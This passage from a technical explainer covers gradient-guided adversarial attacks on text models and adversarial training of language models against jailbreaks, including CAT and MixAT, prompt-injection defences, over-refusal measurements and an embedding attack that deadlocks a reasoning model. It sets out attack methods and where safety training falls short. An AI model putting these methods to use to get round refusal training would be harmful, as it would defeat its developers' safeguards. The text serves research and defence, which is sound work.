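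To check that the attack had not changed the correct answers, Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowd workers classify each of 600 texts. The model had originally classified all 600 correctly, and the attack had then altered half of them so that the model misclassified them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, so people could evidently still tell what the stories were about. The test doesn't show whether they noticed the strange letters, because their task was to sort the stories.

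### When the ranking itself fails

The estimates always rank the swaps correctly in the toy model, but they may not in a deep network, because the gradient is reliable only for small steps and a swap is a large one. If the curvature of the loss is bounded, the bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the step's length. The step from "good" to "film" is about 4.5 times as long as the step from "good" to "fine", so its error bound is about 20 times as large.

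A small addition to the toy model makes the ranking wrong. Suppose it also has a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit adds 3 × max(0, -h - 0.5) to the score, where h is the first coordinate of the summed embeddings. For "good film", h is 0. The unit adds nothing at or near that value, so the gradient and all the estimates stay the same. But for "film film", h is -2.0, so the unit adds 4.5 and raises the score from -0.8 to 3.7. The swap to "film film" still has the highest estimate, but it now lowers the loss by 0.091.

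Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, attribute the poor results of purely gradient-based word attacks to such units and to synonyms whose embeddings may be far apart. Restricting an attack to synonyms therefore doesn't guarantee short steps. *GlitchMiner*, which looks for tokens that language models process abnormally, instead restricts the search to tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, and reports more precise estimates as a result.

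The first-order term can be accurate when a change is gradual. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank single internal vectors of a small language model towards 0 and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. The median fall stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction. The experiment covered eight worked solutions to maths problems and only vectors with a large effect, and individual predictions could be much less accurate than the median suggests. More importantly, a token swap replaces a vector with one in a different direction instead of shrinking it.

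The most recent measurement for token swaps comes from interpretability research. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked for texts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The estimate works the same way for a feature's activation as for a classifier's loss. For each text that an earlier search had passed through, they drew 64 replacements at random from the 1,024 with the best estimates, then ran the model to see which ones actually raised the activation.

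The helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist's 1,024 ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better ranks contained more of the helpful ones. The estimate can therefore separate a promising group of tokens from the rest, but it only weakly predicts which tokens within that group will help. It also had systematic errors. Among replacements to which the language model assigned high probability, some helpful ones had estimates close to the worst in the vocabulary, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

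*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how well the gradient estimate ranks swaps in attacks on dense retrievers, which are search models that turn questions and passages into vectors and return the passages that best match a question. The top-ranked swap was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. With the paper's example vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, a random guess would have a 1 in 32,500 chance of finding the best swap. An attacker who takes the top-ranked swap without checking it will therefore usually miss the best one but often get a good one.

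### Testing the shortlist

The obvious remedy is to discard the swaps with low gradient estimates, then run the model on the rest to choose one. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested this variant, HotFlip+, on a character-level model that detects toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. They counted how many characters each method had to change before the model stopped classifying a comment as toxic.

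| Search | Average number of swaps | Average without the hardest 15% of comments | Time per comment (greedy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, estimates only | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Beam of 5, estimates only | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| Beam of 10, estimates only | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+: beam of 3, exact scores for the shortlist | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

Random swaps took 56 changes on average, so the gradient helps even greedy search considerably. The hardest 15% of comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, which the attacker has to alter one by one. On the other 85%, a wider beam made almost no difference, but using exact scores still reduced the number of changes by about a quarter. A beam of 5 took hardly any longer per comment than greedy search because it needed far fewer steps.

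For generative language models, attackers likewise use the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens and then compute the exact loss for each candidate.

An attack's success also depends on how it spreads the shortlist over the text. In the retrieval attacks that Su and colleagues studied, the usual method picks one position at random and tests the 150 best-ranked tokens for it. (They call this method HotFlip, although the original formula compares all positions at once.) If none of the 150 tokens helps, the search may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. Because the best swaps tend to rank high, Su and colleagues instead tested the top five tokens at each of the passage's 30 positions, which also takes 150 model calls, and moved on to the next five at each position if none helped. Against the retriever ANCE, this raised success rates by 15.24% and 17.44% on two question-answering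 datasets.

A noisy estimate also makes the outcome of a search depend on chance. Cardoso and colleagues repeated such a search several times from the same starting text, varying only the random choices. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. An attacker can guard against this by running several searches in parallel, since only one needs to work.

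### Search without gradients

An attacker who can't see the gradient can still measure which words matter. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), describes the common procedure. The attacker deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with a neutral token such as the unknown-word token, and records how far the model's confidence falls. The attacker then goes through the words from most to least important, trying the permitted replacements for each and keeping the best.

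In the toy review, deleting "good" raises the loss by 0.797 and deleting "film" lowers it by 0.037, so the attacker starts with "good". For a 71-word review with 15 permitted replacements per word, it takes 71 model calls to score every deletion and 14 × 15 = 210 to test the replacements for 14 words, or 281 in total. A greedy search that tests every replacement at every unchanged position before each change would need about 14,000.

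To save computation, white-box attackers often rank words by the length of the gradient at each word's embedding. A long gradient means that the model's output is sensitive to changes in that embedding, not necessarily that the word is important. In the toy model, the gradient is identical at both positions, so this ranking can't distinguish "good" from "film", whereas deletion can. The difference seems to matter less on real models. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the rankings were about equally effective and the gradient took the least computation.

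Lei and colleagues compared three ways to choose word replacements when attacking a convolutional network that reads word embeddings. The attacker may replace up to 20% of the words, each with one of at most 15 paraphrases. The first method chooses replacements from the gradient alone. The second, an exact greedy search, runs the model to score the replacements and changes one word at a time. The third, their own, finds the five words with the largest gradients, tests combinations of replacements for those five, and repeats.

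| Task | Gradient alone | Exact greedy search | Gradient picks the words, exact scores pick the replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Filtering spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Classifying Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The percentages are success rates. The gradient alone took about a seventh of the time of the exact greedy search, and the combined method took between a fifth and a little over a quarter. The combined method also succeeded more often than the exact search. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to dropout, which randomly switched off 5% of their model's units even during testing. This noise made the effect of replacing one word hard to distinguish, while the effect of replacing five was clearer. The advantage might be smaller against a model without such noise.

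The gradient succeeded on AG's News but does poorly here, probably in large part because the attacker has fewer options. An attacker who may change any character to any other has thousands of possible swaps, many of which harm the model, so a rough ranking will find a good one. With 15 paraphrases for a word, the attacker has to choose among a few similar candidates, and the measurements by Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the gradient estimate is too rough to do this well.

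### What greedy search can guarantee

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some convex classifiers. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Each word stands for one number, and replacing the word removes its number from the sum. The first-order estimate makes the problem easy by assuming that the effects of replacements at different positions add up. The attacker can then find the best token for each position separately and change the positions with the highest estimates.

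Exact greedy search can do without this assumption if changes have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest output for the attacker's target class that can be reached by changing only the positions in the set S. The function f is submodular if a further position p never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(S ∪ {p}) - f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {p}) - f(T) whenever T contains S but not p.

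If f is submodular, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network in which each filter, or pattern detector, passes on only its strongest response in the text. Suppose that a filter's strongest response is 1, that one replacement would produce a response of 3, and that another replacement elsewhere would produce a response of 4. The second replacement raises the strongest response by 3 if it is made alone, but by only 1 if it is made after the first. The theorem also requires that the filters' windows don't overlap, that no filter has a negative weight in the output, and that no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response.

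This reasoning works when each window contains one word. Lei and colleagues also state the theorem for longer windows, but two replacements in the same window can reinforce each other. For example, a ReLU filter might respond only when its input exceeds 1.5. If the input starts at 0 and each of two replacements raises it by 1, neither has any effect alone, but together they produce a response of 0.5. Greedy search tests replacements one at a time, so it would find no benefit in either.

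The other simplified network is a recurrent one whose memory is a single number. Its weights on the memory and the output are positive, and its activation function flattens out as its input grows. Neither theorem covers the networks in the experiments, because the LSTM has 512 hidden units and the convolutional network uses dropout, which the theorem for convolutional networks excludes. The theorems therefore don't explain why greedy search often worked in those experiments.

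Even where the guarantee applies, greedy search can fail when a successful attack exists. The guarantee sets a minimum gain, which may be too small to change the model's answer. If the output has to rise by 1 and the best set of replacements would raise it by 1.2, greedy search may raise it by only 0.76.

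## Moving the embeddings themselves

Swapping one token for another usually moves the embedding a long way, so the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect. Changing the embeddings directly allows steps of any length, but the resulting vectors usually correspond to no text, so few real attackers can use them. Developers can use these vectors because they control the embeddings during training, and most work on moving embeddings has aimed to train better or more robust models.

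### One step or several

Join the embeddings of a text end to end into one long vector s. Miyato and colleagues look for the perturbation r that raises the loss L the most among all those with an L2 norm of at most ε. Close to s, the loss changes by about g·r, where g is the gradient of L for s. Among vectors of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as g has the largest dot product with it, so the answer is

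r = εg/‖g‖₂.

The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate by the same amount because it limits the L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, coordinates with larger gradients move further, so most of the perturbation goes to the words the loss is most sensitive to.

In the toy model, the gradient of the score for "good film" is (1, 3, 1, 3), with length 4.47. To raise the loss of this positive review, the perturbation has to point opposite to the gradient. With ε at 0.5, "good" moves from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.89, 0.16) and "film" from (-1.0, 0.2) to (-1.11, -0.14). The score falls from 2.1 to -0.14, which flips the model's answer. Each word moves only 0.35, less than the 0.45 between "good" and "fine", yet swapping "good" for "fine" doesn't flip the answer.

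One step is enough here because the toy model is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so many methods take several shorter steps and compute a new gradient before each one:

r ← r + α∇L(s + r)/‖∇L(s + r)‖₂.

If r becomes longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to that length. This is usually called projected gradient descent, where "projected" means returned to the perturbation ball, not replaced with a token's embedding. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, use K steps of length ε/K. These can't add up to more than ε, so their version never has to shrink r.

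The ReLU unit from the previous section shows how extra steps can help. The unit adds to the score once the first coordinate of the summed embeddings falls below -0.5. With a deliberately large ε of 2, a single step pushes the coordinate past -0.5, which switches the unit on, and ends at a score of -5.66. An attacker who takes small steps and changes direction when the unit switches on can approach the lowest score in the ball, -6.75.

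### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

A limit of ε means little if training can change the scale of the embeddings. Suppose that training multiplies every entry of the toy matrix by 10 and changes the scoring vector from (1, 3) to (0.1, 0.3). Every text keeps its score, but a perturbation of length 0.5 now lowers the score of "good film" by 0.22 instead of 2.24, so the model looks ten times as robust.

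Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings. They replace the embedding vₖ of each word with

(vₖ - m)/σ, where m = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ and σ² = Σⱼ fⱼ(vⱼ - m)².

Here fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the squares, square root and division apply to each coordinate separately. Multiplying the embedding matrix by 10 multiplies both vₖ - m and σ by 10, so the normalised embeddings stay the same. Developers can also freeze the matrix during training, as Liu and colleagues do.

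Normalisation also makes it possible to judge how large a perturbation is, because each coordinate now has a variance of 1 across the words of the training texts. An embedding of 256 numbers therefore has a typical length of about 16, and the joined vector for an average film review of 239 words has a length of about 247. Miyato and colleagues report that an ε of 5 works very well. That is 2% of the whole vector's length, or a shift of about 0.3 per word if every word moves equally.

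### Effects on accuracy

Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed inputs as well as ordinary ones. For each batch of texts, the program computes the perturbation r with the current parameters, holds it fixed, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at both the original embeddings s and the perturbed embeddings s + r. Virtual adversarial training instead penalises any difference between the model's predictions at s and at s + r. It doesn't need labels, so it can also use unlabelled texts. The gradient of this difference is 0 at r = 0, where the two predictions are identical, so the program finds r using the gradient at a point a small random step away from s.

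Miyato and colleagues tested both on IMDB, a set of film reviews with 25,000 labelled for training, 25,000 labelled for testing and 50,000 unlabelled.

| Perturbation during training | Error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 7.39% |
| Random, labelled reviews only | 7.20% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

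Normalisation doesn't explain the improvement, since the model had an error of 7.33% without normalisation. Random perturbations help less because, in a space with so many dimensions, they are almost at right angles to the gradient. To a first approximation, a random vector changes the loss for an average review by 1/300 as much as an adversarial vector of the same length. Still, random perturbations on the labelled and unlabelled reviews achieved about two fifths of the improvement of virtual adversarial training, so part of that method's advantage comes from the unlabelled reviews.

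The method doesn't help on every dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with few labels, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the labelled ones.

All these error rates were measured on unaltered texts. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of stopping it from fitting its training examples too closely.

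Researchers still use it in this way. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six tasks in sequence, then measured its average score across all six. Moving the embeddings during training raised the average from 55.2 to 55.9 with one step, 55.8 with three and 55.9 with ten, while random perturbations gave 55.1. With 200 test examples per task, differences this small could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that extra steps improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

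### Who can supply a vector

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can feed any vectors they like into its first layer, and so can a customer of a service that accepts vectors in place of text. Someone who can only type into a chat window, or place text on a web page the model will read, can't.

An attacker can have white-box access to a model and still be unable to submit embeddings to it. Suppose a company runs a publicly available model behind a text interface. An attacker can download the same model and compute any gradient, but still has to send the company a string. They could replace each perturbed vector with a token whose embedding is nearby, but according to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), this often moves the vectors too far for the attack to work.

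People who run the weights themselves can also retrain the model, so training it to resist moved embeddings probably does little to stop them. This training is therefore mainly useful as a defence if it also protects against changed text. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) train on text instead, partly because attackers of deployed systems supply text.

### Why robustness might carry over to text

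One view is that robustness to moved embeddings is a low-compute proxy for robustness to changed text. If the perturbation ball around each token contained every permitted replacement, a model that gave the right answer everywhere in the ball would also give it at the replacements. In the toy model, replacing "good" with "fine" lowers the score by 1.4, and the worst perturbation of the same length lowers it by 1.41, so a model that withstands the perturbation also withstands the replacement.

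The balls that developers use are usually much too small to contain the embeddings of replacement words. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length in its experiments with large language models. Two embeddings of average length that are within ε of each other have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, and few pairs of different tokens are likely to be that similar. A larger ball would contain more replacements, but it might also contain words of opposite meaning, for which the model should give a different answer.

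Any protection against changed text must therefore come from how training affects the model outside the ball. Smaller gradients could plausibly provide it, since training on moved embeddings favours models that have them. The gradient estimate for a token swap, (e_b - e_a)·g, can't exceed ‖e_b - e_a‖₂‖g‖₂, so a smaller gradient lowers this limit for every swap.

The opposing view is that the two kinds of robustness are different properties. A model can respond weakly to perturbations inside the ball but strongly to those just outside it, and the estimate is unreliable for long steps. A perturbation that keeps one vector per original token also can't imitate an attacker who rewrites a sentence with more words or in another order. Experiments are needed to show which view is closer to the truth.

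### A direct comparison on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues made such a comparison with their character-level classifier for AG's News. They trained one version normally and three with different kinds of perturbation, then attacked all four with character swaps chosen by beam search. For the version with moved embeddings, they adapted the method of Miyato and colleagues to character embeddings and scaled the limit on each character's perturbation to the norm of the embeddings in its word.

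| Perturbation during training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Moved embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Character swaps chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on moved embeddings gave some protection against changed text, but only a little over a third as much as training on real swaps chosen by gradient. It still protected better than training on random swaps, even though random swaps, unlike moved embeddings, produce real strings. Training on real text is therefore not enough by itself, because the changes must also harm the model.

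The comparison favours gradient-chosen swaps in one respect, because the version trained on them was tested on the same kind of change. A test with insertions or whole-word replacements might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the attack succeeded against the best version on more than two thirds of the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack used a single gradient to change 20% of a text's characters at once, whereas the test attack searched step by step.

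### Continuous adversarial training of language models

Searching for harmful swaps during training takes far more computation for a large language model. With ten free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible sequences, and even a search guided by gradients needs thousands of model runs for each training example. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore move the embeddings instead, which they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). They want the model to keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker changes the wording to make it comply.

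For a request of n tokens, the permitted perturbations are

{(δ₁, …, δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i}.

Each token's perturbation has its own limit, ε, whereas Miyato and colleagues set one limit for the whole text. The total perturbation of a request with n tokens can therefore reach a length of ε√n, so longer requests allow larger perturbations. The program first moves the embeddings in ten steps to make a particular harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the model is given the perturbed embeddings. A third term in the loss trains the model on ordinary conversations, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO replaces this term with a loss that penalises moving too far from the original model.

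Xhonneux and colleagues compare the computation that CAT and CAPO need with that of R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real tokens during training. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to construct one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 10 of each, 128.5 times fewer in total. For the whole training run, the paper reports 299 times fewer passes, which matches its total for CAPO. Its total for CAT, 234,000 passes, is too low for 780 training steps with 64 examples each. At 20 passes per example, those steps would take about a million passes, roughly 166 times fewer than R2D2.

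The protection extended to attacks that change the text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. One attack, in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against one trained with CAT. None of the main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without perturbations did not improve its robustness, so the perturbations were necessary. Computing them in one step instead of ten gave similar robustness but reduced usefulness slightly more.

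Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under moved embeddings and its loss under an attack that searches for tokens. This is the most direct evidence for the stand-in view, but it is limited. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation gives with four data points, all the models were versions of Gemma, and the result covers only one type of attack.

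*MIXAT* (2025) tests CAT on newer and larger models and reports each type of attack separately. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests the attacks succeeded on, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Token search, no extra training | Token search, CAT | Rewriting by another model, no extra training | Rewriting by another model, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 55.0% |
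| Llama3-8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |

CAT gives strong protection against token search on all four models, even though no perturbation in training was a real token. It gives much less protection against rewriting, and none on Llama3-8B. A plausible explanation is that token search and CAT both follow the model's gradient, while rewriting changes most of the tokens and their order, which takes the text far from the original embeddings. If so, robustness to moved embeddings can indicate robustness to some changes of text but not to others.

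### Combining moved embeddings with real text

MixAT, the method that the paper introduces, tries to cover both types of attack. It first replaces a harmful request with a paraphrase intended to get past the model's refusal, and then moves the paraphrase's embeddings. In symbols, if R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x, MixAT trains on

{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

This puts the perturbation ball around texts that are already adversarial. By default, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests, with moved embeddings in both cases. A simpler alternative, DualAT, also uses paraphrases and moved embeddings, but never both on the same example.

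The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. The attacker succeeds on a request if any of seven types of attack, including simply making the request, gets a harmful answer. The third column shows how often the model answered harmless requests from XSTest, a set of 250 questions meant to reveal excessive refusal. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Estimated cost |
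|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 56.2% | – |
| R2D2 (token search) | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% | $192 |
| CAT (moved embeddings) | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% | $9 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 56.1% | – |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% | $11 |
| MixAT with some token search | 7.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% | $80 |

Training on either paraphrases or moved embeddings alone leaves most requests open to at least one attack, but training on both removes most of these vulnerabilities. Applying both to the same example leads to fewer successful attacks and fewer refusals of harmless requests than alternating between them. (The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15.0% for MixAT, a difference of one request.) MixAT takes little compute partly because it trains for 300 steps, compared with 760 for CAT, though each MixAT step takes about 50% longer.

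The adversarial examples have to be updated as the model changes during training. When they came from the original model and stayed fixed, the share of requests with a successful attack rose to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B.

Token search remained MixAT's main weakness. It succeeded on 12.5% of requests to Zephyr-7B, the same as with CAT, and on 22.5% of requests to Llama3-8B, compared with 7.5% with CAT. Using real token searches for a tenth of the training examples reduced both of MixAT's rates to 2.5%. As in the experiment on news stories, the best protection against a given change of text came from training on that same change. Adding the searches increased Zephyr-7B's training time from about 2 hours to 16 on the same hardware.

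MixAT made the other three models less useful than their general knowledge scores suggest. Their MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that they answered fell from 98% or more to between 40% and 47%. Some of the robustness therefore comes from refusing more requests of every kind. According to the paper's abstract, the share of requests with a successful attack is below 20%. This is true for both Qwen models, at 15% and 7.5%, but not for Llama3-8B, at 25%.

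### Work from 2026

Later work has mostly refined this approach. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes continuous training as a considerable improvement against discrete attacks that requires far less computation. Other papers propose ways to make it more effective or offer explanations for why it works.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) leaves the perturbations as they are but gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Its method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/τ), where Lᵢ is the example's loss, while ordinary training weights all examples equally. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 10 gives them weights of 45% and 55%, while a τ of 1 gives them 12% and 88%. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

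The method helped most where many attacks still succeeded. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Zephyr-7B with MixAT, the rate fell from 1.25% to 0, a difference of two successes in 160 attempts (40 requests with four types of attack). The tests left out the rewriting attack, on which CAT had done badly, so they don't measure whether the new weights help against it. No attack succeeded on one version of Llama-3-8B, but that version answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests.

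*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for robustness to carry over. It studies linear transformers, a simplified type of network, trained to learn linear regression from examples in their input. The paper derives an upper bound on their error under an attack that adds examples to the input, and this bound falls as the perturbations during training grow. The bound is low when the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, are neither too large nor too small. Multiplying the toy matrix by 10 would also multiply its singular values by 10, so the need to limit their size resembles the problem that normalisation solves. Based on this result, the paper adds a term to CAT's loss and reports a better balance between robustness and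 usefulness. It is uncertain how far the theory applies to real language models, since they are not linear.

Chen and colleagues report a less favourable result for a different task, training models to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they inserted ten vectors into each hidden instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", and then optimised them. They tested six versions, combining three positions for the vectors with either five or ten optimisation steps.

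On a fixed set of test attacks, the success rate was 98.1% without a defence, 1.8% after training on ordinary text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% after training with the optimised vectors. Ten steps always gave more protection than five, but could seriously harm the model's general performance. With the vectors between sentences, going from five steps to ten reduced the attacks' success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues used text attacks in the rest of their work.

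This is weaker evidence against moving embeddings than it seems. The inserted vectors are not small perturbations of existing tokens, so the experiment doesn't test the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. The fixed test is also a poor measure of robustness against an attacker who adapts to the model. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on strong text attacks, it scored 2.3% on the fixed test, slightly worse than the 1.8% for ordinary text attacks. Yet across their experiments, training on strong attacks made adaptive attacks 1.5 to 14.5 times less successful. The fixed test could have missed a similar benefit from the optimised vectors, and only adaptive attacks on the six versions would reveal it.

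## Getting from a changed vector back to real tokens

An attacker who moves embeddings but can only submit text has one step left: replacing each moved vector with a token. The simplest rule, known as projection, picks the token whose embedding is nearest. If v is the moved vector and eₜ is the embedding of token t, projection returns

t* = argminₜ ‖v - eₜ‖₂,

which is the token at the smallest L2 distance from v. This usually cancels the attack. Attackers have tried two main alternatives. One restricts the search to mixtures of real tokens, and the other has a language model choose the tokens.

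### Projection in the toy model

Suppose the attacker moves only the word "good" in "good film", in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Each unit moved lowers the score by √10, or about 3.16. A move of 0.68 takes the embedding from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.785, -0.145) and the score from 2.1 to -0.05, which flips the model's answer. The nearest token to the new vector is "fine", at a distance of 0.245. Projecting the vector onto that token gives "fine film", which scores 0.7, so the attack no longer works.

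A shorter or longer move doesn't help:

| Length of the move | Score with the moved vector | Nearest token | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.47 | good | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | fine | 0.7 |
| 0.68 | -0.05 | fine | 0.7 |
| 0.80 | -0.43 | bad | -0.3 |

The model's answer flips once the move is longer than 0.66, but from 0.70 onwards the nearest token is "bad", which also changes the correct answer. No move in this direction produces an adversarial example.

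A perturbation ball of radius 0.7 around "good" therefore contains successful vectors but no successful word. The only other words inside it, "fine" and "great", both leave the score above 0. A developer who tests the model on the whole ball will find a weakness that nobody can exploit by replacing "good" with another word in the ball.

The vector at 0.68 is only 0.016 past the point where the answer flips, and projection moves it 0.245, almost straight back. The attacker would need either a vector that still flips the answer after a move of that size or a token much closer to the vector.

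The nearest word also depends on how distance is measured. For this vector, it is still "fine" under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, but it is "bad" under L∞ and under cosine similarity, which compares only directions.

### How far apart the tokens are

A perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest other embedding always projects back to the original token. Suppose the nearest neighbour is d away and the perturbation has length r. The moved vector is then r from the original token and at least d - r from every other token, so the original remains the closest whenever r is less than d/2. For "good", half the distance to "fine" is 0.22.

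In real models, this limit is large compared with many of the perturbations that researchers study. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the L∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.072 and 0.134, so few tokens have a neighbour that a tiny step could reach.

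The perturbations in that work change each coordinate by at most 0.001 or 0.002. The closest pair of tokens is 15 to 30 times that distance apart, and a typical pair of neighbours is 53 to 106 times that distance apart. Zhang and colleagues prove statements about the model's internal behaviour that hold for every vector in the perturbation ball, for example that one part of the network always gives the most weight to the same token. Such a proof covers infinitely many vectors, but the only one that corresponds to actual text is the original. The paper therefore presents its guarantees as statements about continuous perturbations, not word replacements.

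Liu and colleagues tested projection on Llama 3.2 3B. They moved the embeddings of texts from six tasks in a single step, with an L2 limit of 0.1 for each text, and then found the token nearest to each moved vector by cosine similarity. No token changed on any task. Even in the closest case, the original token's similarity was 0.073 higher than the next candidate's. This result is unsurprising, because the average shift per token was between 0.001 and 0.008.

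Yet in another test, which may have used more steps, Liu and colleagues lowered a model's average score across the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3 by moving the embeddings. They take the unchanged tokens as a sign that the perturbations are hard to perceive. For an attacker who needs text, however, unchanged tokens mean that projection returns the original input and the attack has no effect.

### An optimised vector that no token could replace

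Larger perturbations do reach other tokens, but they may lose their effect when the vector is converted to one of those tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* studies a single vector placed in front of a question. The attacker optimises the vector to keep the model from finishing its answer, with no limit on how far the vector can move. On R1-Llama, a model with 8 billion parameters, the vector worked on every question in an initial test. Projecting it to the nearest token typically returned the attack's loss to its level before optimisation.

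The paper looks for the reason in several ways. One experiment optimises two vectors, v₁ and v₂, from different random starting points and evaluates the attack along the line between them:

v(α) = (1 - α)v₁ + αv₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The loss is low at both ends of the line and rises only moderately near them, so each end vector can be displaced somewhat without the attack failing. When the researchers projected each point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at the ends. They conclude that, as in the toy model, the nearest token is farther away than the attack allows.

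If so, a vector that tolerates more change might still work after projection. The researchers therefore added random noise to the vector at every optimisation step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per coordinate. The maximum is ten times the standard deviation of the numbers in the model's embedding matrix (about 0.02). The optimisation still succeeded, but the attack failed after projection at every noise level.

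Random noise probably imitates projection poorly. Noise is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it changes the loss little, whereas projection moves the vector back towards real tokens, a region the optimiser left because the loss was high there. An optimiser can also make a vector less sensitive to noise by lengthening it, which would move it even further from the tokens.

The researchers also tried projecting every 300 steps during the optimisation and continuing from the resulting token. Each time, the loss jumped up and then fell again, and the jumps did not get smaller. The toy model shows how this can happen. Moving a further 0.25 from "fine" lowers the score from 0.7 to -0.09, but the nearest token is still "fine". Repeating the move and the projection gives the same result each time, because the gradient contains no information about the projection.

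Using L1 distance or cosine similarity didn't help, nor did reducing the number of dimensions before projecting. With ten vectors instead of one, the loss recovered faster after each projection, but the jumps remained large. All these experiments used one model and one kind of attack, and every variant picked the token nearest to a freely optimised vector. They are good evidence against this way of finding text, but some text might still have the same effect as the optimised vectors.

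### Relaxation

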